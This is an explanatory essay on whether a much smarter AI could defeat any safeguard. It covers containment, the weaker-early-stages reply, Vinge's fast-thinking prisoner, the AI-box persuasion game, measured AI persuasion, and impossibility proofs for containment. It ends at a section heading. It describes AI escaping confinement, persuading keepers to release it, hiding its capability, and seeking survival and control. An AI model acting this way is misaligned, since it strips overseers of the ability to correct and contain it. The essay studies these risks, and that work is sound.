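# Would a superintelligent AI outthink any control? The objection, and the reply from weaker early stages

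## The objection and the reply made to it in 2015

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, as quoted in Web Summit's *Godfather of AI*, defines superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Many proposals for keeping such systems safe meet the same objection, that the AI will be much smarter than us and so will find a way around them. The standard reply is that an AI that ends up much smarter than humans may first pass through stages where it is not, and that safeguards can work during those stages.

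The objection applies to two kinds of safeguard, containment and alignment. Containment limits what an AI can reach or affect, whatever its goals are, for example by running it on a computer with no outside connection. Alignment means giving an AI goals and dispositions that its developers, or humanity at large, would endorse. The problem is more obvious for containment, because a superintelligence that wanted to get out might find a way. Alignment runs into the same problem earlier, during training, because trainers have to judge the behaviour of an AI they may no longer understand.

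The reply depends on what happens between AGI and superintelligence. Early-stage AGI is roughly as capable as people overall, though perhaps far ahead of them in some skills and behind in others. Takeoff is the transition from early-stage AGI to superintelligence. It is gradual if it takes years and fast if it takes weeks or less. The capability gap, which is the difference in ability between an AI and whoever oversees it, opens during takeoff. Press reports sometimes treat AGI and superintelligence as the same thing. For example, the CNN report *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive superintelligent AI* (Egan, 2025) gives AGI as another name for superintelligence. A reader who adopts that usage cannot state the reply, because no AGI would then be weaker than a superintelligence.

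### Armstrong's list and the comment beneath it

The exchange that puts the matter most plainly took place in March 2015 on LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Stuart Armstrong (2015), in *New(ish) AI control ideas*, listed eight easy responses that will normally dispose of any proposal for controlling AI:

1. The AI is much smarter than us.
2. The proposal is not well defined.
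3. The agent or an outsider can hack the set-up, and extra restrictions encourage the agent to hack them.
4. The agent will resist changes.
5. Humans are open to manipulation and seduction.
6. The design will not stay stable once the agent modifies itself or creates other agents.
7. Unrestricted search, in which a system looks through every possible plan for the best one, is dangerous.
8. The agent has dangerous goals, or will develop them.

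Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, drew up the list to attack it. He had come up with sixteen ideas during a two-day solitary retreat, and later added notes of "big doubts" to two of them. Most of the entries on the list describe problems a designer could try to fix, for example by making a vague proposal precise or looking for a design that survives self-modification. The remark that the AI is much smarter than us doesn't identify a specific problem. It applies equally well to every proposal, so a critic can make it without reading the proposal.

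Jim Babcock, a LessWrong developer who comments as jimrandomh, replied to that remark. Babcock saw "a fairly high probability" that the AGI we get will end up much smarter than us but "passes through earlier stages where it isn't", and concluded that people should keep the strategies that work only on weaker AGIs and prepare to use them, while "not relying on them too heavily". The programme for the *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)*, a 2016 event at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, lists a talk by Babcock on containing AGI. The talk went with a 2016 paper Babcock co-wrote on how to build environments where people can safely test an AGI with unknown motives and abilities.

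Babcock meant the weaker methods to supplement stronger ones, not replace them. In another comment in the thread, Babcock reported being "very worried" about any AGI launched without a well-specified goal, transparent workings and the best feasible attempt at a proof of correctness, and wanted many further precautions as well. Babcock also suggested some advantages that developers might give to the people who question a confined AGI. Another commenter, Gram_Stone, raised a version of the objection in reply, saying that a sufficiently intelligent AGI would almost certainly take those advantages into account. That may well be right, but it depends entirely on the AGI being "sufficiently intelligent", and it leaves open how well the same precaution would work against an AGI of roughly human ability.

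### The objection premise by premise

Written out in full, the objection runs as follows:

1. Developers will at some point build an AI much smarter than any human.
2. That AI will have some reason to get around the safeguards that humans place on it.
3. An AI much smarter than the people who devised a safeguard can find a way around it.
4. The only AI that a safeguard ever has to deal with is the much smarter one.
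5. Therefore every safeguard that humans devise will fail when they need it.

The computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has publicly argued for most of this argument. Egan reports that Hinton, discussing plans to keep AI submissive, told a conference in August 2025, "They're going to be much smarter than us." Hinton supported premise 2 by claiming that any smart AI system will quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. For premise 3, he said that AI systems might one day control humans as easily as an adult can bribe a three-year-old with candy.

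The one-sentence form of the objection leaves out premise 4, and the conclusion does not follow without that premise. Premises 1 to 3 imply only that every safeguard will fail once a much smarter AI arrives. All three could be true of a safeguard that works for years before then.

In the comment, Babcock denies premise 4 but does not dispute the others. Babcock accepts premise 1 by writing "eventually much smarter than us", and accepts premise 3 for the strategies in question by saying they "only work on weaker AGIs". The comment makes no claim about superintelligence, so someone could agree with all of it and still believe that no human safeguard would hold a superintelligence even briefly. The denial of premise 4 is also a forecast, to which Babcock gave only a fairly high probability. If an AGI were already much smarter than its makers when it emerged from development, premise 4 would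 be true and the objection would succeed.

### Four conditions on which the reply depends

Early-stage AGI could do serious damage, and a safeguard that prevents such damage is worth having even if it fails later. The larger hope is that safeguards on weaker AGI will also reduce the danger from the superintelligence that follows. That requires more, because a safeguard that worked perfectly on weaker AGI might still do nothing to reduce that later danger.

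The weaker early stages might not last long enough for people to make use of them, since a fast takeoff would allow only a few weeks. People who expect a fast takeoff usually cite recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors with little human help. Forecasts of how long takeoff would last differ widely.

People might also misjudge which stage they are in. Babcock advised using the weaker methods without relying on them, but people can follow this advice only if they can tell when an AI has become too capable for a method. This is difficult because early-stage AGI has uneven abilities, and the skill that defeats a given safeguard may not be the one testers measured. Scheming, in which an AI deliberately hides its aims from its developers in order to pursue them later, would make it harder still, because a scheming AI may have reason to look weaker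 than it is.

A safeguard that holds for three years and then fails delays the problem by three years. The superintelligence will be just as dangerous unless people have used that time well, for example by finding a better method of alignment or agreeing to build nothing stronger.

Last, the results have to carry over to stronger systems. An alignment method that passes every test on early-stage AGI is of little help later if it stops working as capability rises, which the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect to happen. This condition doesn't apply if people use the time to agree on a halt and the halt holds, because then nobody needs a method that works on superintelligence.

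The larger hope requires all four of these to hold. If each had a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all four hold would be 0.7⁴, or about 24%. But they are probably not independent. A gradual takeoff would give people more time to measure and to work, and their results would have to carry over smaller steps, so the true figure should be higher than 24%.

### Defence in depth

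Babcock presented the advice as a case of defence in depth, the engineering practice of using several protections so that a system stays safe even if some of them fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of a nuclear plant, which needs surveillance and emergency plans as well as reliable normal operation. The idea is often pictured as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, each with holes, where an accident gets through only if the holes line up.

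If three layers each fail 20% of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If the failures are fully correlated, so that whenever one layer fails the others do too, all three fail together 20% of the time and the extra layers add nothing. Dung and Mai give a more extreme example, in which ten independent techniques that each fail one time in ten all fail together one time in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together one time in ten, and a developer would do better with a single technique that fails one time in a hundred. Babcock set the same condition in 2015, writing that a collection of tricks amounts to progress if the tricks are compatible and "their failures uncorrelated".

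Even partial correlation between the layers' failures makes them much more likely to fail together. Suppose that one time in ten the AI is capable enough to defeat all three layers at once, and that the rest of the time each layer fails independently about 11% of the time. Each layer still fails 20% of the time overall, but all three now fail together about 10% of the time, more than twelve times as often as if their failures were fully independent. Testing the layers one by one would not reveal this.

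A smarter opponent is likely to cause this kind of correlation. Accidents tend to be independent when their causes are unrelated, such as a worn valve and an inattentive operator in another building. An intelligent opponent, however, can look for a single course of action that gets past every layer and wait for the right moment to take it. The layers may also all depend on the same thing, such as humans' ability to tell good behaviour from bad, and a wide enough capability gap removes it for every layer at once.

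Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses of this sort by checking seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. They marked four of the techniques as vulnerable to one of these conditions, very high or suddenly rising capability, and a fifth as unclear. Training on human ratings breaks down once the raters cannot tell whether a system's statements are true. Another technique, in which two AIs debate in front of a human judge, should help the judge evaluate more than they could alone. Dung and Mai doubt that this help extends without limit, since gorillas could not judge a debate between humans in any format. When a weaker AI supplies the training signal for a stronger one, a sudden jump in capability can leave the weaker system too far behind to give useful feedback.

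The overlap is not complete. Dung and Mai judged that rising capability would not particularly threaten representation engineering, which reads and alters a model's internal activity, or iterated amplification, in which humans break hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems to learn from. They call their analysis exploratory, and it leaves out monitoring and similar controls, so it is better evidence about alignment than about containment. Still, it suggests that combining safeguards helps most while the capability gap is small, and that the 0.8% figure should be expected only with weaker AGI, if at all. Dung and Mai also recommend keeping some methods in reserve in case conditions change, much like Babcock's advice to keep strategies and prepare to use them.

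### The objection in current debate

Hinton was still making the objection in August 2026, when he told CNN that people will not keep control of these systems by "just outthinking them" (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*). His comments followed a run of incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments and hacked into other systems, so safeguards can evidently fail at the weaker stages too. But Hinton also thought that people might still be able to make AI care about them, "because we're still in control". This is the weaker-stages reply, with the added claim that people should use the time to work on alignment.

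Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, give some idea of how common the objection is. They had three language models extract guests' chains of reasoning about AI from transcripts of 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long interview programme that has featured many AI researchers and executives. They then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one and looked for the earliest premise on which the two differed. Of 1,118 pairs, 1,072 contained a real disagreement. About 37% of these began with a dispute over cause and effect, and only about 1% with a moral one. Three of twelve themes made up nearly 48% of the causal disputes: the basic nature of the risk, the course the technology will take, and whether human control and safeguards can work. The objection belongs to the last theme, where one side holds that superior intelligence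 inherently brings a loss of human control.

Counting pairs inflates such figures because each guest's conclusion is counted dozens of times. The numbers are smaller in Truong and colleagues' catalogue of the arguments. Four speakers argue that an intelligence gap makes AI uncontrollable, and ten that self-improving AI will escape human control. On the other side, two speakers argue that step-by-step development lets people add controls at each stage, and two more that physical limits will leave society time to respond. Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, but more of these guests make the objection than the reply.

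Truong and colleagues use as a worked example the disagreement between the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who finds extinction scenarios implausible, and Roman Yampolskiy, who considers it impossible to control either AGI or superintelligence. Using language models, they traced the disagreement to whether anyone can control advanced AI at all. LeCun argues partly that AGI will arrive gradually and so leave time to develop safety measures, much as Babcock had suggested. He also holds that good design can control an AI's behaviour, and he does not restrict this claim to weaker systems. Babcock's 2015 position lies between the two. Like LeCun, Babcock thought safeguards had a chance in the early stages, but did not dispute Yampolskiy's view of superintelligence.

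## Vinge's confined fast thinker and Yudkowsky's AI-box game

People who think a much smarter AI could get around any safeguard have mostly argued from illustrations, because nobody has a superintelligence to test. The two best known are a thought experiment from 1993 and a role-playing game that began in 2002. In both, the AI is confined to a sealed computer and can affect the world only by communicating with its human keepers.

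### A prisoner who thinks a million times faster

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, devised the thought experiment in reply to the engineer Eric Drexler, best known for ideas about nanotechnology. Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) accepted that superhuman machines were coming and that they would be a threat. Drexler nevertheless thought that people could hold such machines inside physical confinement or built-in rules, examine their results and use those results safely. (Drexler's later work took a different line. A 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute argued that rapid AI progress does not depend on self-transforming AGI agents in the first place.)

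In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He compared the machine to a person imprisoned at home, with only a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Vinge had little doubt that within a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. The machine would escape through its useful output. Drexler's masters want that output, so they cannot block this route without giving up their reason for building the machine.

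The argument depends mostly on the prisoner thinking a million times faster than its masters. At that ratio, the prisoner gets about 11.6 days of thinking time for every second that passes outside, and about 2,700 years for every day. If the escape plan takes five years to work out, the masters have a little over two and a half minutes to notice that anything is going on. The table shows how much thinking time the prisoner gets at this ratio and at two lower ones.

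| Time outside | Prisoner 50 times faster | Prisoner 1,000 times faster | Prisoner 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 50 seconds | 17 minutes | 11.6 days |
| 1 hour | 2 days | 6 weeks | 114 years |
| 1 day | 50 days | 2.7 years | 2,700 years |
| 30 days | 4 years | 82 years | 82,000 years |

If the prisoner thinks only 50 times faster than its masters, the same five-year plan takes more than five weeks of outside time, during which the masters can ask questions, compare answers and change the arrangements. A master who spends ten minutes reading a message gives this prisoner about eight hours to prepare the next one, while Vinge's millionfold prisoner would get 19 years. Fifty guards could also put in as many hours as this prisoner, while matching Vinge's would take a million. Fifty people working for a day are still not as good as one mind working for 50 days, because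 many problems are hard to divide. The prisoner therefore keeps a large advantage, roughly that of a litigant who gets seven weeks to prepare each filing while the other side gets a day. People do sometimes win lawsuits from the weaker position, but it is hard to imagine anyone winning against an opponent with 2,700 years to prepare each filing, which is what Vinge's prisoner would have.

Two further assumptions help the prisoner at any ratio. One is that the masters leave the machine running while they think and sleep, although they own the computer and could stop it. The other is that the prisoner knows enough about the masters, since extra thinking time doesn't supply facts. A plan that depends on how a particular guard reacts to a particular suggestion has to wait for the reaction, and at a ratio of a million, a ten-minute reaction takes 19 years of the prisoner's time. Vinge doesn't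 discuss either assumption, perhaps because neither seems likely to matter when the prisoner has thousands of years.

### Faster minds and different minds

Vinge called a mind of this sort, human-equivalent but with a faster clock, weakly superhuman, and expected it to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. A strongly superhuman mind would differ in kind. Vinge illustrated the difference by asking whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. Presumably it would not, and a strongly superhuman mind might likewise have thoughts that no human would reach with any amount of time. Vinge admitted that it is hard to say precisely what such a mind would be like, but believed that thinking about it would give the best guesses about the future.

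The dog also shows a limit of the prisoner story. If speed adds nothing to a mind that lacks the relevant ability, the prisoner's millions of extra hours help only with problems a human could solve given enough time. Persuading a guard is probably one of these, since human prisoners have done it, but finding a security flaw that no human engineer could ever understand is not. The case for strong superhumanity is therefore more worrying than the case for the fast prisoner, but also much vaguer, because nobody can do a calculation like the one above for a difference in kind.

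### Why safe machines might lose to unsafe ones

Drexler's other option was to build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge objected that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than unrestricted versions, and that competition between people would then favour the more dangerous models. He argued similarly that the economic and military advantages of automation are so compelling that a law against building superhuman machines would merely ensure that someone else built them first.

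This argument doesn't depend on the AI being smarter than anyone. It applies to any safeguard that makes an AI slower or less useful, including physical confinement, since a machine is less useful without an outside connection. The argument is stronger when the safeguard reduces performance more. Developers might well accept a safeguard that slows their product by 2% and drop one that halves its usefulness. The argument also depends on rivals being unable to agree on common limits, and several proposals published in 2026 try to bring about such an agreement. This is a problem for the weaker-stages reply, because developers might leave out safeguards even if they would work well on early-stage AGI.

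### The AI-box game

Eliezer Yudkowsky's AI-box game grew out of a disagreement about whether a human guard could keep an AI contained. He presents it as a dialogue in which one person proposes sealing an AI in hardware with a single channel to its programmers. The other replies that this might work for an AI "dumber-than-human", but that a transhuman AI, one well beyond human ability, would convince its keepers to let it out. The first person cannot imagine any argument that would do this, because a guard can always say no. They test the question with a game in which one plays the AI and the other the gatekeeper, talking by text in a private channel for at least two hours. The gatekeeper may resolve beforehand never to open the box. If the box stays shut, the AI player pays the gatekeeper a small sum.

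Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and against David McFadzean in July 2002 for $20. Both gatekeepers let him out. In a later post, *shut up and do the impossible*, Yudkowsky reported three more games for stakes in the thousands of dollars. He won the first and lost the other two, for a total of three wins in five games.

After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down a fuller set of rules. Some help the AI player. The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, cannot consult real colleagues, and has sole authority to release the AI. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say it has provided one, and both players then treat the cure as real. Other rules help the gatekeeper. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases the AI. Tricks don't count,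 even ones that would free an actual AI, such as getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint for a dangerous machine.

The players also agree never to reveal what they said unless both consent, and nobody has published transcripts of Yudkowsky's games. He reasoned that a reader who saw the winning argument would say "Oh, I wouldn't have been convinced by that", and go on believing that no argument could work. The secrecy prevents this reaction, but it also stops anyone from checking whether the winning argument would work outside a game.

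Others have repeated the game since. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, Tuxedage reported two wins, one as the gatekeeper and one as the AI. Tuxedage thought that winning as the AI was far easier than most people assume, and afterwards drew up altered rules. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes another player's loss. A more sceptical essay, *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment*, says the AI side has won about half of all games and calls this surprising, since the gatekeeper can always win by refusing. The essay suggests that the world would look different if a few hours of talk could so easily wear down a person's commitments, and asks the reader to consider what would happen if Yudkowsky went to prison.

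### What a few secret games can show

The games show that people can be wrong when they say no one could ever talk them into opening the box. At least some gatekeepers who believed this opened it within hours. In each case, an ordinary human with no speed advantage played the AI. A much more capable AI would probably do at least as well with the same gatekeeper under the same rules.

The games cannot show how often this would happen. Three wins in Yudkowsky's five games would be compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 15% to about 95% even if the games were a random sample, which they are not. Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only people who advocated boxing an AI and said they could not imagine being persuaded, and players in the wider community choose which games to report. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

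A more serious difficulty is that the game's stakes are low. A gatekeeper who opens the box loses a few dollars and perhaps some pride. Someone guarding a real AI would believe that opening the box might kill people, and would probably have an employer, colleagues and a procedure to follow. Because the transcripts are secret, nobody can tell whether the winning arguments would work under those conditions or depended on the gatekeeper treating the exercise as fiction. Yudkowsky suggested variants with a committee of gatekeepers, or with a gatekeeper who lacks the authority to release the AI, but had no time to run them himself. Those variants would be better evidence about real containment than another game with a single guard.

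### Measured persuasion by AI

Researchers have since used published methods to measure how well AI persuades people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) reported three experiments with a combined sample of 76,977, which they believed to be the largest investigation of the subject. Adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked by text with one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes, and rated the statement again. In each conversation, the model had instructions to push a particular stance on one of 707 issues.

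On average, the persuasive conditions moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. One month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. The models were most persuasive when they included many factual claims in their messages, but the settings that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

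If the objection is right, AI should become more persuasive as it becomes more capable. In these experiments it did, but slowly, gaining about 1.6 points with each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model. A millionfold increase would add about 9.5 points if that trend continued, which is a large assumption. How developers trained the models afterwards mattered more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers treated as equal in scale, differed by 3.5 points. All of these models date from May 2025 or earlier, and computing power is only a rough stand-in for capability, so the trend is weak evidence about superintelligence. It does suggest that persuasive power doesn't jump as models get bigger, at least over the range tested.

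A second set of experiments is more relevant to Vinge's distinction between faster minds and different ones. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did. Eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap only slightly.

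The researchers then made the AI write replies of human length at human speed. The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write replies of about 54 words, while the AI had produced 294 words almost at once. With the new limits, its advantage over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. So the AI matched some of the best human debaters at their own speed and length, and had beaten them by writing faster and more. In Vinge's terms this is weak superhumanity, though a much milder case than a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than its captors.

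These studies did not test gatekeepers. Their participants had no duty to resist and little to lose by changing their minds, and shifting ten points on a scale of agreement is very different from doing something one has sworn not to do. AI can also change people's behaviour, though. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on actions such as signing petitions. The setting matters a great deal. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a single open conversation in a survey shifted views by 0.36 standard deviations, ten times as much as eight weeks of covert persuasion did. People who set out to discuss a topic with an AI are easier to persuade than people who are using it for something else, and a gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's game has to discuss the topic for two hours.

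### Aguirre's "Control Inversion"

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, restated the objection in the 2025 essay *Control Inversion*. He argues that superintelligent agents would take power away from the people who build them, though those people expect to gain it. In his view, humans control an AI only if they can understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that people could not control a superintelligence in this sense, even if its goals were perfectly aligned with theirs.

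The essay's main illustration is a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the rate of the company. When the executive sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass for the staff, or ten working weeks. Clark (2025), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 435*, explains that the staff cannot wait that long for every decision, so they find well-meaning ways to bypass the executive, and power passes to the company. This matters for the objection's second premise, that the AI will have some reason to get around its safeguards, because nobody in the story is hostile and the only reason needed is that the safeguards are slow.

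Aguirre gives arguments about speed, scale, skill and competition. The slow executive is an argument about speed, and so is a remark in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025), that someone running a thousand times faster than you would have to wait hours or days for each small piece of feedback. On scale, Aguirre points out that an owner might have 50 autonomous systems working in parallel, more than one person could follow even if each ran at human speed. The essay's warning that AI could spread by itself is also about scale. Its claim that control sets humans against something more strategic and more capable is about skill, as is the gap in depth of thought, which Aguirre compares in the interview to a fern trying to control General Motors. Aguirre also argues that competition and the economic pressure to delegate will undermine whatever controls people devise, which is close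 to Vinge's point about unrestricted machines.

At a ratio of 50, the arguments from speed and scale are weaker than they look. Chief executives already run companies whose staff do thousands of times more work in a day than any one person could read about, using deputies, auditors and rules about which decisions need approval. Aguirre grants, in the same interview, that a system that has to keep coming back for approval "runs at your speed". On this account, an AI gets ahead of its overseers only after people have decided to let it work without them. They may well decide that, because waiting is expensive, but the safeguard would then fail because of competitive pressure, and the AI's speed would contribute only by making that pressure so strong.

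The essay also leaves room for the reply from weaker early stages. Aguirre allows that people might be able to build controlled superintelligence by using formally verified systems (ones mathematically proven to behave as specified) and expanding their capability gradually and with extreme care. But he thinks this would require almost completely reversing current priorities, and he expects AGI to lead to superintelligence much faster than most people assume.

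### Which arguments apply to early-stage AGI

Vinge's prisoner, strong superhumanity and the fern all depend on an enormous gap between the AI and its keepers. Someone who relies on the weaker-stages reply can accept all three, because an AGI of roughly human ability doesn't get 2,700 years of planning time each day or have thoughts that its keepers could never follow. Measured contests between unequal players give better evidence than these illustrations of how large a gap in skill must be before the weaker side reliably loses.

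The arguments from modest speed and from large numbers do apply at early stages. AI already writes faster than the people it talks to, and a developer with an early AGI can probably run many copies. Oversight therefore takes a lot of resources well before it becomes impossible.

Yudkowsky designed the game to make a point about transhuman AI, but it bears more directly on early-stage AGI because both players are human. If a person can sometimes talk a determined gatekeeper into opening the box, an AGI with human-level persuasion could sometimes do the same. A lone guard with the authority to release the AI is therefore a poor safeguard even at the weaker stages, and people who hope to use those stages will need one that does not depend on a single person's resolve.

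Vinge's competition argument doesn't depend on a gap in ability between the AI and the people controlling it. The argument may be strongest early on, when the restrictions have obvious drawbacks and the AI still looks manageable. A developer who drops the restrictions then gains an immediate advantage and may see no harm from it for years.

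## The proof that no program can screen every program for harm

Vinge argued against confinement with an illustration, which a reader can always answer by imagining a better prison. Alfonseca, Cebrian and four colleagues (2016) offered a proof instead. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, they argued that containing a superintelligence is "in principle, impossible" because of limits on what any computer can compute. The Max Planck Society publicized the journal version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), on a press page titled *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. If that headline followed from the proof, the objection's third premise, that a much smarter AI can find a way around any safeguard, would be proven mathematically.

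### The halting problem

A program that counts down from ten and then ends will stop, and one that keeps adding one to a number will run forever. With other programs, it is hard to tell whether they will stop. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes one that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes. Suppose it stops when it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which is still unproved, holds that no such number exists, so the program runs forever if the conjecture is true and stops if it is false. Running it would settle the question only if it stopped, because even after a trillion steps it might stop at the next one.

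The halting problem is to find a single method that takes any program and any input and always works out correctly, in a finite time, whether the program will stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists. His argument can be put in three steps:

1. Suppose there is a program Halt(T, I) that always gives the right answer about program T running on input I.
2. Use it to build another program, Contrary. Given the text of a program P, Contrary runs Halt(P, P) to find out whether P would stop if it received its own text as input. If the answer is yes, Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, Contrary stops at once.
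3. Run Contrary on its own text. If Halt predicts that it will stop, it loops forever, and if Halt predicts that it will loop forever, it stops. Halt is wrong either way, so no program can do what step 1 supposed.

Computer scientists call a problem undecidable if no method solves every instance of it. Many instances may still be easy, such as the countdown program.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues consider a function Harm(R, D), which returns true if running program R on input D would harm humans and false if it would not. A second function, Control(R, D), blocks the program in the first case and lets it run in the second. They then show that Harm cannot exist:

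1. Suppose Harm gives the right answer, in a finite time, for every program and every input.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can affect nothing, and then carries out an instruction that harms people.
3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful instruction only if T stops. If T runs forever, HaltHarm harms nobody.
4. Harm therefore returns true for HaltHarm exactly when T stops on I.
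5. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm does not exist.

The argument works whether Harm simulates programs, reads their code or uses a method nobody has thought of. If T is the Goldbach program, for example, a correct Harm would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture.

The corollary is that the containment problem is "incomputable", because a perfect Control would need a perfect Harm. This result depends on Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment, which requires a strategy to stop the machine when there is reason to predict harm and let it act otherwise. Blocking every program would stop all the harmful ones, but it would not count as containment because it would block the harmless ones too.

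### Where superintelligence comes in

None of the five steps depends on a program being intelligent. HaltHarm can be a few lines long, and the Goldbach program inside it only does arithmetic. The argument applies to superintelligence through a separate assumption, that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program. But an ordinary laptop can do this too, apart from its limited memory, and so can "a man provided with paper, pencil, and rubber", as Turing put it in a remark that Alfonseca and colleagues quote. The same argument would therefore imply that nobody could contain a laptop that had one harmful command.

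Alfonseca and colleagues more or less accept this. They point out that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't set off a chain reaction that transmits missile launch codes, yet people use their phones every day without starting a nuclear war. They doubt that superintelligence would be safe in this practical sense, partly because machines that learn are hard to predict. That worry is reasonable, but it does not follow from the theorem.

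The 2021 version is also more cautious than the preprint. Its abstract says that "total containment" is impossible, and a new paragraph explains that "no single algorithm" can solve every instance of the problem. The paragraph adds that, at best, people would have to accept an error rate that is arbitrarily small but not zero. A safeguard with that error rate would be excellent.

### A program that can be checked

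Although the general problem is undecidable, some programs can be checked for harm in a minute. Suppose a medical pump runs a program that reads a patient's blood sugar as a whole number from 0 to 255, divides it by ten and rounds down, replaces any result above 10 with 10, and then delivers that many units of a drug and stops. Suppose also that the only harm in question is delivering more than 10 units. The program never does this because it caps the dose at 10 units, and it always stops because it has no loops. Trying all 256 readings would confirm this.

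If the program first runs an arbitrary computation and the pump delivers 50 units when that computation ends, this is HaltHarm again, and no method can judge it correctly for every choice of computation. A cautious checker can still prevent harm by accepting only programs that have no loops and that cap the dose just before delivering it. The checker accepts the first program, rejects the second and never accepts a harmful one. It also rejects many harmless programs, including HaltHarm when the computation would have run forever. Engineers already use checkers like this. Pérez-Acle gives the example of the eBPF verifier, which admits an extension to an operating system's core only if it can prove the extension safe.

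The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge drew the same distinction in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It pointed out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers likewise want to know about particular programs, which they can write to be easier to check. The Centre added that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines.

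Alfonseca and colleagues had already rejected this kind of restriction. They argued that a machine able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need a fully general programming language and the state of the world as its input. They may be right, since many AI agents now write and run their own code. But this is a claim about what makes an AI useful, and the theorem doesn't support it. It is closer to Vinge's point that safe machines might lose out to more capable ones.

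Even with its proof, the pump program could still hurt someone, because the proof covers only the harm that somebody wrote down. Ten units might be too much for a small child, for example. Alfonseca and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the programming language contains an explicit instruction for harming humans. Real AI systems act through conversations, purchases and code, and nobody knows how to write a complete definition of harm for those. In practice this is probably a bigger obstacle than undecidability.

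### Yampolskiy's case that AI is uncontrollable

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) collects impossibility results from thirteen fields to argue that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He also offers a paradox of his own, in which an AI is ordered to "Disobey!" The AI can obey that order only by disobeying it, so no AI can follow every possible order. This is true, but it applies equally to a perfectly loyal human servant.

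Yampolskiy uses Rice's theorem of 1953, which extends Turing's result about halting to any question about what programs do, provided the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. He accepts that researchers could avoid the theorem by designing a particular AI to be safe, instead of testing an arbitrary one "as if gifted to us by aliens". But he thinks safety researchers probably won't be the ones to build the first AGI. A leading machine-learning conference might draw 10,000 people and its safety workshop 100, which suggests that about 1% of researchers work on safety. Even if each of them were ten times as productive as the others, their chance of building the first AGI would be about 9% (10 ÷ 109). Yampolskiy concludes that there is a 91% chance of having to deal with an arbitrary AI.

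Conference attendance is a crude guide to who will build AGI. More seriously, the argument misapplies Rice's theorem, in which "arbitrary" means that one method has to handle every possible program. An AI built by people who gave no thought to safety would still be one particular program. It might be extremely hard to verify, as today's large neural networks are, but the theorem gives no reason to think that verifying it is impossible.

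Yampolskiy also disagrees with his critics about how much safety is enough. Where human extinction is possible, he writes, "there is no such thing as partial safety". Haider, who also argues that AI containment is impossible, defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. If safety requires perfect certainty, the theorem is a serious obstacle, but by that standard people aren't safe from the ordinary computers that help run nuclear arsenals either.

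*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) uses the 2021 result more carefully. It treats undecidability as evidence against general guarantees of alignment, but grants that people may be able to verify restricted systems.

Yampolskiy himself leaves some room for the weaker-stages reply. He calls methods that limit what an AI can do "at best temporary safety measures", and thinks that solving easier versions of the control problem could help researchers build up a set of safety mechanisms. Babcock similarly advised keeping the strategies that work only on weaker AGIs.

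### Systems that always halt

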